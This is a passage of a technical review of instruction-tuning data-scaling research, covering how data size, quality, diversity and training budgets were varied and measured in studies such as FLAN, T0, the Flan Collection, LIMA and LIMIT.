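# Scaling studies of instruction data: quantity, quality and diversity

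## What instruction tuning is and how a data-scaling experiment works

Instruction tuning trains a language model that only continues text to carry out requests. Developers take a model that has already learned to predict text and train it further on examples that each pair an instruction with a good response. Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021), in *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, used the term for training on a collection of datasets described through instructions in ordinary language. Their model got better at kinds of task it had not seen during the tuning.

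Good training examples are expensive because people have to write them, or a stronger model has to generate them and someone has to filter the output. It therefore matters how many a model needs. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) tuned a chat model on 1,000 examples, while *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues, 2026) describes modern training pipelines that use millions. Researchers study this question with data-scaling experiments, in which they train copies of one model on different amounts of data and compare the results. The findings conflict a good deal, often because the researchers varied different things or measured success differently.

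### Pretraining and fine-tuning

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pretraining, it learns to predict each next token across a huge body of text. Wei and colleagues started from a model with 137 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network), pretrained on 2.49 trillion tokens of web pages, computer code, dialogue and Wikipedia. A model that has been pretrained but not trained to follow instructions is called a base model. It holds a great deal of information but doesn't reliably answer questions. It may well continue a question with another question, because lists of questions are common on the web.

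Supervised fine-tuning, or SFT, continues the training on example responses. In one of the examples in *LIMA*, the instruction comes from someone who is starting a book club with friends and wants an email to invite them. The response opens with "Here is an example email invitation for a book club" and goes on to a subject line, a greeting, a few friendly sentences and gaps for the date and the sender's name. The model reads instruction and response as one sequence. At each position in the response it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the training algorithm adjusts the parameters to raise the probability of the token that the example contains. The quantity that this procedure reduces is the loss:

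$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $x$ is the instruction, $y_1$ to $y_T$ are the tokens of the response, and $p_\theta$ is the probability that the model gives with its current parameters $\theta$. A response token to which the model gave a probability of 0.9 adds 0.11 to the sum, and one to which it gave 0.1 adds 2.30. The tokens of the instruction add nothing. The model still sees them, since every prediction depends on $x$, but it gets no practice in producing them. In a conversation with several turns the same rule covers each of the assistant's turns, as Wang, Ivison and colleagues (2023) spell out in *How Far Can Camels Go?*

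The conventional instruction-tuning loss counts only response tokens, so two datasets with the same number of examples can supply very different amounts of training signal. *Instruction Tuning With Loss Over Instructions* (2024) counts instruction tokens as well. *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization* (2025) gives prompt and response tokens separate weights, and the conventional loss is the special case where the prompt weight is 0 and the response weight is 1.

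### What "data size" counts

Suppose a team picks 100 tasks, such as summarisation, and draws 500 examples from each, for a total of 50,000 examples. If the responses average 200 tokens, the set has 10 million response tokens. The examples may include only 12,500 distinct prompts, with four responses to each. If training passes over the set three times, the model processes 150,000 examples and 30 million response tokens. The team could report almost any of these figures as the size of its data, and some can double while others stay the same. For example, collecting four more responses to each prompt would double the number of examples without adding any prompts or tasks.

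Differences in response length cause the most trouble in practice. In *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026) trained models on 5,000 examples from each of four business datasets and found that response tokens per example differed between the datasets by a factor of 18 to 23. The datasets with more tokens also ended with worse loss, though with only four datasets it is hard to separate length from subject matter. Among the public datasets that Wang and colleagues compared, responses averaged 31 tokens in a 100,000-example sample of Flan V2 and 358 tokens in the 168,864 examples of ShareGPT, a collection of user-shared conversations.

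*A Scaling Law for Token Efficiency in LLM Fine-Tuning* (Lagasse, Kierans and colleagues, 2025) defines dataset volume as the number of examples multiplied by their average length in tokens. Readers need both factors as well as the volume, because 1,000 examples of 500 tokens have the same volume as 5,000 examples of 100 tokens.

The training set is often a mixture of several datasets in chosen proportions, and then even the full count of examples can be misleading. Wei and colleagues took at most 30,000 examples from any one dataset, but their sampling rule gave a dataset no extra weight for examples beyond the first 3,000. A dataset with 30,000 examples therefore contributed no more to the training than one with 3,000.

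### Fixed epochs or a fixed update budget

An epoch is one full pass over the training set. An update is one adjustment of the parameters, computed from a small batch of examples, and the update budget is the total number of updates in a run. Anyone who varies the number of examples has to decide whether to hold the number of epochs or the update budget constant. The arithmetic for batches of 32 examples is as follows.

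| Distinct examples | Updates, if every run has 3 epochs | Epochs, if every run has 6,000 updates |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 94 | 192 |
| 8,000 | 750 | 24 |
| 64,000 | 6,000 | 3 |

If the number of epochs is fixed, the largest run gets 64 times as many updates as the smallest, so a better score may come from longer training as much as from new examples. This design is close to what happens when a developer collects more data and trains as before. *LIMA* used it, with 15 epochs as the standard setting. If the number of updates is fixed instead, all runs train equally long, but the smallest repeats every example 192 times. This design suits a developer who has a set amount of compute and is deciding whether to use it on new examples or on repeats. Wei and colleagues used it and gave every model 30,000 updates.

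Comparing only single-epoch runs can hide the benefit of repeating a smaller dataset. Kopiczko and colleagues trained the base model Olmo3-7B on reasoning traces, which are long worked solutions, usually from a stronger model. Each run had 51,200 updates of one example each. The model scored 17.7% on the 2024 problems of AIME, a mathematics competition, after one pass over 51,200 traces, and 42.3% after sixteen passes over 3,200 traces.

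O'Neill and colleagues seem to reach the opposite conclusion, but the two teams used different measures of success. When O'Neill and colleagues trained models on 10,000 distinct examples instead of making more passes over 5,000, keeping the total number of example passes the same, prediction error on unseen responses fell in all 12 comparisons, by 16% on average. Prediction error on unseen responses also kept rising with repetition in Kopiczko and colleagues' runs, even as scores on competition problems improved.

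### Quality and diversity

Researchers use "quality", like "size", to mean different things. Some mean correctness. Kopiczko and colleagues sorted reasoning traces by whether the final answer was right. They also varied the strength of the model that wrote the solutions, using one with 0.6 billion parameters and another with 8 billion. Zhou and colleagues put great weight on style. They wanted every response to sound like a helpful assistant, so they removed forum answers written in the first person. Their quality filter also removed answers under 1,200 or over 4,096 characters.

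It is hard to change one property of a dataset without changing another. Two of the datasets that Wang and colleagues compared, Alpaca and GPT4-Alpaca, each have 52,002 examples and prompts of about 28 tokens. The OpenAI model Davinci-003 generated Alpaca, and the stronger GPT-4 helped produce GPT4-Alpaca. But the average response is also longer in GPT4-Alpaca, at 162 tokens rather than 65. If a model does better after training on GPT4-Alpaca, the reason may be GPT-4's greater ability or the longer responses.

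Diversity can mean the number of tasks, the spread of the prompts or the variety of the wording, and one can easily change without the others. Wei and colleagues wrote ten instruction templates for each dataset. Most of these changed the wording but kept the task the same, while a few reversed the task. *From Macro to Micro* (2025) points out that researchers can vary the diversity of the instructions or of the responses, and its measures include the share of word sequences in a dataset that are unique.

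Other measures represent each example as a point in a space of meanings, then calculate how far apart the points lie or how well a selection covers the larger pool it came from. *Measuring Data Diversity for Instruction Tuning* (Yang, Nan and colleagues, 2025) tested eleven existing measures on 53 training sets of 10,000 examples each. Variety of vocabulary was only weakly related to how well the resulting models performed, since strong and weak training sets had a similar range of words. A finding about wording may therefore be weak evidence about the spread of prompts.

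### Four ways to measure the outcome

The oldest measure in this literature is the score on held-out tasks, which have no examples in the training set. *Large Language Model Instruction Following* (Lou, Zhang and Yin, 2023) distinguishes success on new instances of a familiar task from success on a new task, and this measure counts only the second. Researchers differ on what makes a task new. Wei and colleagues sorted their 62 datasets into twelve clusters by task type and called a dataset unseen only if no dataset from its cluster was used in training. To test whether a model could tell if one sentence follows from another, they excluded all datasets of that type from training, along with the paraphrase datasets.

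Open-ended requests have no answer key, so researchers have a judge evaluate the responses, either a person or a strong language model. The judge may rate single responses, as in *LIMA*, where ChatGPT graded helpfulness from 1 to 6, or compare two models' responses to the same request. A model's win rate is the share of these comparisons it wins. Human judges are fairly consistent. In *LIMA*, pairs of crowd workers agreed 82% of the time, with half credit when only one of them called a tie, and GPT-4 agreed with crowd workers 78% of the time.

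Tests with checkable answers need no judge. A grade-school mathematics problem has one correct answer, and a computer program either passes its test cases or fails them. Only some of these tests are held-out tasks, since a training set may contain plenty of mathematics.

The last measure is validation loss, the average prediction error on example responses that the researchers kept out of training. It is precise and takes little compute, but it is the furthest from what users care about, because a model can write an excellent answer in words unlike the reference response and score badly. Zhou and colleagues found that as training went on, perplexity (a rescaled form of the loss) got worse on held-out examples while ChatGPT's ratings of the responses went up. O'Neill and colleagues, however, found that runs with lower validation loss generally got higher task scores when they changed only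 learning rate and batch size, for one model, one dataset and one fine-tuning method. The relation broke down across model families. Even before fine-tuning, Llama models had lower loss than Qwen models of similar size on some datasets and still did worse with the judge.

These measures can rank the same two datasets in different orders. When Wang and colleagues tuned a 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model on Alpaca, GPT-4 preferred its responses to Davinci-003's 21.9% of the time. Tuning on GPT4-Alpaca instead raised the win rate to 63.1%. But the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of factual knowledge, rose only from 45.0 to 46.9, and the score on a multilingual question-answering test fell from 31.1 to 23.5. Across their models, the win rate rose with the number of different tokens in a response, so longer and more varied answers probably explain some of the 41-point increase.

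### Reading a data-scaling curve

A data-scaling curve plots performance against the amount of training data with everything else held fixed. Take an invented model that scores 40 after training on 1,000 examples and gains 2 points with every doubling. Its score at $N$ examples is

$$S(N) = 40 + 2\log_2(N/1000)$$

If a model scores 40 after training on 1,000 examples and gains 2 points each time the data doubles, it reaches 52 at 64,000 examples, after six doublings. The first additional 1,000 examples add 2 points, while the last 1,000 add less than 0.05. On a chart with an ordinary horizontal axis, the curve seems to level off around the middle. On a logarithmic axis, where each doubling takes up the same width, it is a straight line, so the pattern is called log-linear growth.

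A plateau, by contrast, is a range in which even doubling the data brings no measurable gain. On a test of 200 questions, a model that gets about half of them right has a standard error of about 3.5 points, so a steady gain of 2 points per doubling would be lost in the noise between one dataset size and the next. An experimenter who tried only 32,000 and 64,000 examples on such a test could easily report a plateau where there is none. Whether a 2-point gain justifies the cost of another 32,000 examples is a separate question.

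### The superficial alignment hypothesis

Much of the argument over these curves concerns the superficial alignment hypothesis, which was proposed in *LIMA*. It holds that a model acquires its knowledge and capabilities almost entirely in pretraining, and that alignment (instruction tuning and any later training towards what users prefer) teaches it which "subdistribution of formats" to use when interacting with users. Zhou and colleagues inferred that if alignment is mostly about style, a rather small set of examples should be enough to tune a base model. A data-scaling curve would then rise briefly and level off early.

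The hypothesis is harder to test than it sounds. In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) object that nobody had defined "knowledge", "capabilities" or the formats, so supporters and critics could each interpret the terms to suit their evidence. Critics took the hypothesis to predict that performance saturates with little fine-tuning, then pointed to tasks that need a lot.

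Vergara-Browne and colleagues propose measuring the length of the shortest computer program that brings a given base model to a given score on a task, counting any training data or new parameters the program needs. For some tasks, 151 kilobytes were enough for strong performance. They decline to set a length below which a program counts as superficial, so the hypothesis becomes a matter of degree, to be judged separately for each task. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) also found that results differ by task. Superficial changes alone made a base model's output safe and non-toxic, but the model still fell short of the fully aligned model on grade-school mathematics and a test of truthfulness.

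An early plateau would fit the hypothesis, but it could also come from a judge who responds mainly to style. The first question is therefore where returns flatten, and on which measure. The second is whether weaker base models need more data. If tuning only brings out abilities learned in pretraining, extra examples may do little for a weaker model unless they supply the missing ability. The third question is why developers who train on ever larger mixtures keep getting higher benchmark scores if a small set is enough.

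## Experiments that add more tasks

In early data-scaling experiments, between 2021 and 2023, several groups took datasets built to test language software, rewrote them as instructions, trained models on increasing numbers of these tasks and measured the results on held-out tasks. Scores mostly kept rising until there were no new tasks to add, while the benefit of adding more examples of the same tasks ended much sooner.

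### Turning old datasets into instructions

Natural language inference, for example, is the problem of telling whether one sentence follows from another. Its datasets contain labeled pairs of sentences. A template turns each pair into a request such as "If {Premise} is true, is it also true that {Hypothesis}?" and its label into "yes", "maybe" or "no". One template can produce thousands of examples with very little effort, so the method suits experiments that need many tasks. But the responses can be no more detailed than the original labels, which are often a word or a short phrase.

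Wei and colleagues tested breadth with their tuned model, FLAN, by adding one cluster of related datasets at a time. They held out natural language inference, commonsense reasoning and closed-book question answering (factual questions with no source text supplied), and trained on between one and seven of the other clusters, starting with the one that had the most tasks. The average held-out score rose with each addition except sentiment analysis, and it had not levelled off at seven clusters. Every run had the same update budget, so the broader mixtures did better without extra training. But the clusters were always added in the same order, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the number of clusters from the effect of which ones were added early.

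The instructions mattered as well as the number of tasks. Wei and colleagues trained one model on bare inputs and outputs and another on inputs labelled only with the name of the task and dataset. Both did substantially worse on held-out task clusters than FLAN, the model trained with instructions. Instruction tuning helped less on commonsense and coreference tests that already took the form of finishing a sentence or paragraph. FLAN beat its untuned base model on only three of these seven tests.

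Sanh, Webson and colleagues (2021), in *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization*, published a similar experiment within weeks. Their model, T0, started from the 11-billion-parameter version of T5, a family of Google models first trained to fill gaps in text. T0's base model was then trained to continue ordinary text for another 100 billion tokens. The team held out four kinds of task from T0's training. T0 improved on its base model on every held-out dataset and matched or beat the much larger GPT-3 on 9 of 11.

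Sanh and colleagues varied the number of prompts per dataset separately from the number of datasets. They had many wordings to draw on because 36 contributors had written prompts in whatever style they liked. For each test, they reported the median score across several prompts, and the spread between prompts to measure how much the wording mattered. More prompts per dataset consistently raised the median and narrowed the spread. More datasets generally raised the median but did not consistently narrow the spread, so developers can't rely on new tasks alone to help a model cope with unfamiliar phrasing.

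### More tasks or more examples of each task

FLAN and T0 drew on 62 datasets each. With so few, it is hard to tell how far adding tasks keeps helping, or whether adding more examples per task would have been a better use of the same effort. Wang, Mishra and colleagues (2022) could study both questions in *Super-NaturalInstructions* because 88 contributors helped them assemble 1,616 tasks of 76 types. They held out whole types for testing and dropped any training task that came from the same source dataset as a test task, which left 757 English tasks for training. They scored responses with ROUGE-L, which measures the overlap in wording with a reference answer on a scale from 0 to 100.

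Their three curves, drawn mostly with the 3-billion-parameter T5, looked quite different:

- As the number of training tasks grew, the held-out score rose log-linearly all the way to 757.
- As the number of examples per task grew, the score saturated at 64.
- As the size of the base model grew, the score rose log-linearly.

At 64 examples for each of 757 tasks, the training set has 48,448 examples. The average task in the collection had 3,106 examples, so about 2% of them were enough. This is probably because the test measures only what carries over to other tasks. Once a model has learned what a task requires, further examples make it better at that task, and Wang, Mishra and colleagues warn that they may also make it overfit. Examples from the test tasks themselves are still very useful. An 11-billion-parameter T5 scored 74.3 when the team trained it directly on 1,000 examples from each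 test task, compared with 62.0 for a model of the same size that had to generalise from other tasks.

On this test, training on nearly six times as many tasks roughly made up for using a model one size smaller. T5-Large scored 48.0 after training on all 757 tasks, while the 3-billion-parameter model, the next size up, scored 48.4 with 128 tasks.

In *OPT-IML*, Iyer, Lin and colleagues (2022) tuned OPT, a family of base models from Meta, and capped the dataset size used to decide how often to sample from each dataset. A cap of 128 gave results close to those with a cap of 4,096, and every capped model beat the uncapped one on average. The cap limits a large dataset's share of the training but not the number of distinct examples the model can see. The result therefore supports balance between tasks, but it doesn't show that extra examples add little. The evidence for a limit near 64 examples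 comes from the direct test by Wang, Mishra and colleagues.

### Three levels of generalisation

Held-out tasks vary widely in difficulty. A model trained on several question-answering datasets may do well on another one but poorly on word analogies if it has trained on nothing similar. Iyer and colleagues merged eight existing collections into one with 1,991 tasks, then tested the tuned model separately on tasks from categories absent from training, new tasks from familiar categories, and new examples of tasks it had trained on.

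OPT-IML tuned the 30-billion-parameter OPT on 16, 64, 256 and 1,024 tasks for 4,000 updates each, with each set containing the smaller ones. Adding tasks brought the largest gains on task categories absent from training and on new tasks from categories included in it. Scores on the training tasks stayed flat, even when the added tasks were closely related to them.

Iyer and colleagues got less consistent results when they added whole categories of tasks, going from 4 to 16, 64 and 93. On held-out tasks, scores rose when the prompt contained only an instruction (the zero-shot setting), but tended to fall when it also contained worked examples (the few-shot setting). The four starting categories already held 673 tasks, about as many as most other experiments ended with, so the experiment provides little evidence about the first few hundred tasks. Its mixed few-shot results are also a reason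 not to assume that the log-linear curve continues indefinitely.

### The Flan Collection: from 8 tasks to more than 1,800

Google researchers scaled the same approach up to about 1,800 tasks. Chung, Hou and colleagues (2022) first used this collection in *Scaling Instruction-Finetuned Language Models*, where the largest model was Flan-PaLM, a tuned version of the 540-billion-parameter PaLM. Iyer and colleagues credit that work with impressive gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, and BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 23 difficult tasks, but report that their own OPT models did worse on both after training under similar settings.

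Longpre, Hou and colleagues (2023), in *The Flan Collection*, then examined which choices made the collection effective. To test the effect of task count, they tuned five sizes of T5 (Small, Base, Large, XL with 3 billion parameters and XXL with 11 billion) on random subsets of 8, 25, 50, 100, 200, 400 and 800 tasks and on the whole collection. The paper gives the total as 1,873 tasks in one place and 1,836 in another. Every subset included the same eight tasks, four of question answering and four of natural language inference. They tested the models on these eight tasks and on MMLU, which they treated as held out.

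On the familiar tasks, scores peaked at around 200 training tasks and then declined. Larger models peaked later and declined less. On MMLU, scores rose log-linearly with the number of tasks and were highest with the full collection for every model except T5-Small, which peaked earlier. *A Survey on Large Language Models with some Insights on their Capabilities and Limitations* (2025) summarises the wider literature as showing that performance rises with the number of tasks and then plateaus. That description fits this experiment's results on the familiar tasks much better than its results on MMLU.

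Other results in the same paper count against simply collecting as many tasks as possible. Longpre and colleagues also tuned the 3-billion-parameter T5 separately on each of the older collections. Super-NaturalInstructions, with around 1,600 tasks, produced a zero-shot MMLU score of 35.6, while the original FLAN data, with 62 datasets, produced 41.4. Removing Super-NaturalInstructions from an equally weighted mixture of sources lowered MMLU from 47.3 to 46.8. Removing instead the part of the T0 data that FLAN lacked, which has far fewer tasks, lowered it to 44.7. The log-linear curve describes random draws from one pool, and a thousand tasks from another pool may help much less.

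Longpre and colleagues estimate that about 94% of OPT-IML's tasks also appear in the Flan Collection. Yet their 3-billion-parameter model scored 50.3 on zero-shot MMLU, while the 175-billion-parameter OPT-IML model scored 49.1. Since the tasks are nearly the same, the difference must come from the base model, the prompts' wording and layout, or the mixture proportions.

Some of the variety that helped didn't require new datasets. Longpre and colleagues inverted existing tasks, for example by supplying an answer and asking for the question. When they left out the inverted tasks, zero-shot MMLU fell from 50.3 to 41.7, while the score on familiar tasks stayed at 73.8. Including worked examples in just 10% of the training prompts, which made those prompts few-shot, also raised zero-shot scores by more than 2 points.

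### Why small models gained here and lost in FLAN

Wei and colleagues had found almost the opposite for small models. They tuned models with 422 million, 2 billion, 8 billion, 68 billion and 137 billion parameters on about 40 tasks. Tuning substantially improved scores on held-out tasks for the two largest models but lowered them for the three smallest. They suggested that learning the 40 tasks may have used up all of a small model's capacity and left it worse at new tasks, while a large model would have room to learn both the tasks and how to follow instructions.

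The Flan Collection results are hard to square with that explanation. T5-Base has roughly 220 million parameters, and its MMLU score was still rising with more than 1,800 tasks. If 40 tasks filled a model with 8 billion parameters, a model a small fraction of that size should have had no room left. But the two experiments differ in several other ways:

| | FLAN | The Flan Collection |
|---|---|---|
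| Base models | 422 million to 137 billion parameters | Five sizes of T5, up to 11 billion |
| Training tasks | About 40 | 8 to more than 1,800 |
| Compared with | The same model before tuning | The same model tuned on fewer tasks |
| Held-out test | Three whole clusters | MMLU |
| Result for small models | Worse after tuning | Better with more tasks, though T5-Small peaked early |

The curve that Longpre and colleagues drew for a small T5 starts at eight tasks, so it can't rule out an initial loss. The model could get worse when it first trains on eight tasks, then recover as more are added, and the curve would look the same.

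Still, tuning seems to have helped T5 more. Wang, Mishra and colleagues tested an untuned 11-billion-parameter T5, which scored 30.2 on their held-out tasks, while their tuned model of the same size scored 62.0. That is a large gain for a model only slightly bigger than the 8-billion one that FLAN's recipe harmed. However, the untuned score was hardly better than the 28.5 they got by copying the answer to one of the worked examples in the prompt. Untuned T5 followed instructions so poorly that tuning could hardly make it worse. Wei and colleagues, by contrast, gave their untuned models prompts designed for GPT-3, which suit a model that only continues text, so their tuned models had to beat a stronger baseline.

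MMLU may also be an easier held-out test than the ones Wei and colleagues used, because they removed from training every dataset of the type they were testing. Each Flan Collection run trained on several sets of school science questions, and MMLU consists largely of exam questions. Iyer and colleagues, who used many of the same training datasets, classed MMLU as a new task from a familiar category. Training on exam questions might make a small model better at other exam questions but worse at a kind of problem it wasn't trained on.

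Limited capacity may still play some part. It would explain why scores on familiar tasks fell after about 200 tasks, and why they fell less in the larger T5 models. But adding tasks to a run of fixed length also leaves less training for each one, which could cause a similar decline. Tuning one small base model on both mixtures, then comparing each result with the untuned model on the same tests, would settle the question. Until then, the harm from FLAN tuning at 8 billion parameters seems more likely to reflect one recipe and one set of base models than a minimum size for instruction tuning.

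### Machine-written tasks

People had written the datasets behind all these collections, which limited the supply of new tasks. In *Unnatural Instructions*, Honovich, Scialom and colleagues (2022) had a language model invent new ones. They showed three examples from Super-NaturalInstructions to text-davinci-002, an OpenAI model that could already follow instructions, and asked it for a fourth. By repeating this with five different sets of three, they collected 68,478 examples from 15 written by people.

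The quality was poor by the usual standards. In a manual check of 200 examples, 56.5% were correct; the others had a wrong output, an input that didn't match the task, or an instruction that made no sense. But the examples were very varied, covering 117 different tasks, 85 of which occurred only once.

Honovich and colleagues trained the 11-billion-parameter T5 on between 250 and 64,000 of these examples. Performance grew log-linearly over the whole range on the Super-NaturalInstructions tests and on LMentry, a test of basic language abilities. Training on equally large samples from Super-NaturalInstructions also produced log-linear growth.

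These curves are consistent with the limit of 64 examples per task, because the number of tasks grew along with the number of examples. If 200 machine-written examples contain 117 tasks, a larger sample will contain many more. Even the 64,000 examples from Super-NaturalInstructions come to fewer than 100 per task, so most of that curve lies below the point where Wang, Mishra and colleagues saw saturation. Longer training may also account for some of the rise. The standard setting in *Unnatural Instructions* was three epochs with batches of 16, which means about 47 updates for 250 examples and 12,000 for 64,000. If the scaling runs used it, the model trained on the largest sample received over 250 times as many updates as the one trained on the smallest.

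At 64,000 examples, training on the human-made data scored higher on the Super-NaturalInstructions tests (54.0 against 51.9), but training on the machine-written data scored higher on LMentry (42.0 against 34.6). Honovich and colleagues then added machine-written paraphrases of the instructions, bringing the total to 240,670 examples. The LMentry score rose to 50.7, close to the 52.2 of a Flan-tuned T5 trained on about 60 times as many examples. The Super-NaturalInstructions score fell to 49.3, probably because the original examples followed that collection's format and the paraphrases diluted it. The paraphrases also helped on LMentry when the total number of examples stayed the same, so the benefit came partly from the variety of wording.

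This method still needs a capable teacher to write the outputs, though a model that can't follow instructions may be able to invent useful ones for the teacher to answer. In a smaller test with 2,000 examples, the trained model scored 48.7 when text-davinci-002 wrote both the inputs and the outputs, and 44.2 when untuned GPT-3 wrote the inputs and text-davinci-002 answered them. When GPT-3 wrote the outputs as well, the score fell to 4.1, mainly because GPT-3 often didn't stop generating when it should have.

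### Choosing tasks for newer models

All of these task-count curves come from base models from 2022 or earlier. Newer base models have trained on much more text, and it is not yet known whether they would still improve log-linearly as the number of conventional language tasks grows to a thousand. Recent work studies which tasks to include and how much weight to give each. *ADAPT* (2025), for example, trains three base models of around 1 billion parameters on 20 task types, using an algorithm that learns how to divide a fixed number of training tokens between the tasks.

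*From Task Affinities to Optimal Allocations* (2026) reports results for the older Llama-2-7B trained on 25,000, 50,000 and 100,000 examples. With a random mixture, adding examples raised scores on some benchmarks and lowered them on others. A mixture based on the relations between tasks scored best at all three sizes on a broad knowledge test, a test of multi-step reasoning and BIG-Bench Hard, where it led two simpler mixtures by up to 7 points. The experiment varies the number of examples and their allocation among tasks, so it can't extend the older task-count curves. It suggests that after the first 25,000 examples, the kind of examples a developer adds can matter more than the number.

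Which tasks to add depends on what the model will be used for. *The Inherent Limits of Pretrained LLMs* (2025) sorted 13 tests into four that had served as training tasks, three related to them and six unrelated, and found that closeness to the training tasks consistently affected a tuned model's performance. Some of that difference may be due to difficulty, because the unrelated group includes grade-school mathematics and tracking shuffled objects, which are hard for many models whatever they have trained on. The result still fits the older experiments, in which new tasks helped most when they resembled the test in content or format.

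### Short answers and open conversation

These experiments don't show how many examples a chat assistant needs. Sanh and colleagues usually scored T0 by taking the available answer to which it assigned the highest probability as its choice, so a model could do well without writing anything. Wang, Mishra and colleagues had their models write responses, but they acknowledge that their data is skewed towards tasks that call for short responses. They also asked crowd workers to compare the responses with the reference answers, and the workers' ratings tracked ROUGE-L almost perfectly across models. This supports using ROUGE-L to score these tasks, but it doesn't show whether people would enjoy a long conversation with the model.

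The data that most improves conversation can differ from the data that most improves test scores. When Longpre and colleagues ranked their sources by how much each contributed to MMLU, dialogue came last, together with program synthesis, so a developer who selected tasks by their effect on MMLU would cut the conversations first. They also note that tuning on human feedback had produced strong results on open-ended requests but worsened performance on many traditional language tasks.

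## Chat experiments graded by human or model judges

About a thousand good training examples can be enough for a chat assistant to do well when people or strong language models grade its responses. The best-known evidence is *LIMA*, in which Zhou and colleagues trained one model on 1,000 examples and another on 52,000, and people tended to prefer the first. Later experiments with similar grading found that scores rose with more data for some base models and stayed flat for others, and part of the disagreement comes from the judges.

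### What the 1,000 examples contained

Three quarters of the LIMA examples came from internet communities, and the team wrote another 200.

| Source | Examples | Average response in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Stack Exchange, science and technology sites | 200 | 523 |
| Stack Exchange, other sites | 200 | 530 |
| wikiHow articles | 200 | 1,811 |
| Stories from Reddit's r/WritingPrompts | 150 | 274 |
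| Super-NaturalInstructions | 50 | 92 |
| Written by the team | 200 | 334 |

Stack Exchange is a network of question-and-answer sites whose users vote on the answers. Zhou and colleagues took the highest-scoring questions within each site that made sense from the title alone, and kept the top answer if its score was at least 10. They sampled across sites and wikiHow categories to cover a range of subjects, and chose the Reddit stories by hand. They wrote their own responses in one tone, often acknowledging the question before answering it. The set also includes 13 toxic or malicious prompts, with responses that partly or fully refuse them.

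The responses in this dataset total about 685,000 tokens. WikiHow supplies more than half of those tokens but only a fifth of the examples. Alpaca's responses are much shorter, averaging 65 tokens, and total about 3.4 million. Alpaca therefore has 52 times as many examples but only about 5 times as many response tokens.

### How people rated the 65-billion-parameter model

Zhou and colleagues made LIMA by tuning the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA, a base model from Meta. They chose a checkpoint from between the fifth and tenth epochs by hand, using 50 separate prompts. The main test used 300 prompts, 70 from Reddit and 230 written by team members who had not written the training prompts. For each prompt, crowd workers compared LIMA's response with another model's and marked one as better or neither as significantly better.

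LIMA's response was at least as good as GPT-4's in 43% of comparisons, Claude's in 46%, Bard's in 58% and DaVinci003's in 65%. These figures include ties, so people strictly preferred GPT-4 57% of the time. Even so, the result was surprising in 2023 because LIMA, fine-tuned on 1,000 examples, did better than DaVinci003, which OpenAI had trained with human feedback, a more elaborate method than supervised fine-tuning.

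The comparison with Alpaca is closer to a test of data quantity, because the team tuned the same 65-billion-parameter base model on both datasets. People tended to prefer LIMA, but the datasets also differ in who wrote the responses, how long they are and how carefully anyone checked them. The result is good evidence that 1,000 carefully prepared examples can beat 52,000 less carefully prepared ones, but it can't show how LIMA would compare with a model tuned on 52,000 examples prepared with the same care.

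LIMA may also have had a small advantage because its test prompts resembled its training data. The two groups of prompt writers had significant contact before they started, and Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that some shared assumptions are visible in the data. To see how much the model depended on familiar prompts, they graded its responses to 20 prompts with no related training example. They rated 45% excellent, 35% acceptable and 20% failures. In their main sample of 50 prompts, most of which had a related training example, the figures were 50%, 38% and 12%. With only 20 prompts, the difference could easily be due to chance.

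Adding a few dialogues to the training data greatly improved the model's conversation. The original 1,000 training examples contained no dialogues, and the model failed on 15 of 42 turns in 10 test conversations. After the team added 30 dialogues and retrained from the base model, it failed on 1 of 46 turns, and the share of excellent responses rose from 45.2% to 76.1%. This fits the superficial alignment hypothesis well, since 30 dialogues can hardly have taught the model much about the world. Refusals were less reliable, as the model responded safely to only 6 of 10 prompts with malicious intent after training on 13 examples of toxic or malicious requests.

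### The three ablations

Zhou and colleagues then ran ablations, changing one property of the data at a time to see which mattered. They used the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, sampled five responses to each test prompt and had ChatGPT grade their helpfulness from 1 to 6. They could tune this smaller model on 1,000 examples but found training more stable with at least 2,000, and they used 2,000 in the tests of diversity and quality.

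To test diversity, they compared training on filtered Stack Exchange answers with training on wikiHow articles, whose prompts all ask how to do something. The model trained on Stack Exchange scored significantly higher, but they concede that other differences between the sources may have contributed. Length could be one, since wikiHow responses are more than three times as long. Another could be that wikiHow articles are written for a general audience, while Stack Exchange answers respond to one person's question.

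The quality test is better controlled because both training sets came from Stack Exchange. The model trained on filtered answers scored 0.5 points higher than the model trained on unfiltered ones. However, the filters selected for length and an impersonal tone as well as for votes, so the gain may come partly from a style that suits an assistant, and the test doesn't isolate the effect of correctness.

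To test quantity, the team drew samples of filtered Stack Exchange answers, with the largest 16 times the size of the smallest. Scores did not improve as the samples grew. If the smallest sample had 2,000 examples, as in the other two tests, the largest had 32,000. Larger samples also meant more training updates, which did not help either.

Zhou and colleagues concluded that diverse prompts with high-quality responses matter more for performance than quantity alone. But they never increased quantity and diversity together, because all the added examples came from the same network of sites. The team also chose the highest-scoring questions first, so larger samples may have included somewhat weaker ones.

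The grading scale could also have hidden a modest gain. If more data improved one response in ten from a 4 to a 5, the average would rise by 0.1. But if grades have a standard deviation of 1 and the five responses to a prompt get similar grades, the 95% interval for an average over 300 prompts is about ±0.11, so a gain of 0.1 could not be distinguished from noise. Any improvement too small to move a response to the next grade would also go undetected.

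### LIMIT: the judge and the benchmarks disagree

In *LIMIT*, Jha, Havens and colleagues (2023) tested small datasets with both a judge and standard benchmarks. They tuned MosaicML's base models MPT-7B and MPT-30B on LIMA and on much larger sets that the company had used for its own chat models. The larger sets had 59,300 examples for the 7B model and 56,200 for the 30B model. Both consisted largely of short answers, and the 30B model's set included many reading-comprehension questions and mathematics problems.

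Jha and colleagues scored the models on 34 benchmarks covering knowledge, commonsense, language, symbolic problems and reading. Tuning on LIMA improved both base models, but the larger sets improved them more. The researchers attribute the difference to the kinds of task in the data. The number of examples doesn't explain it, since a random 5,000 of the 59,300 examples in the 7B model's larger set gave the same score as the full set, and a random 1,000 of 56,200 did as well as the full set for the 30B model.

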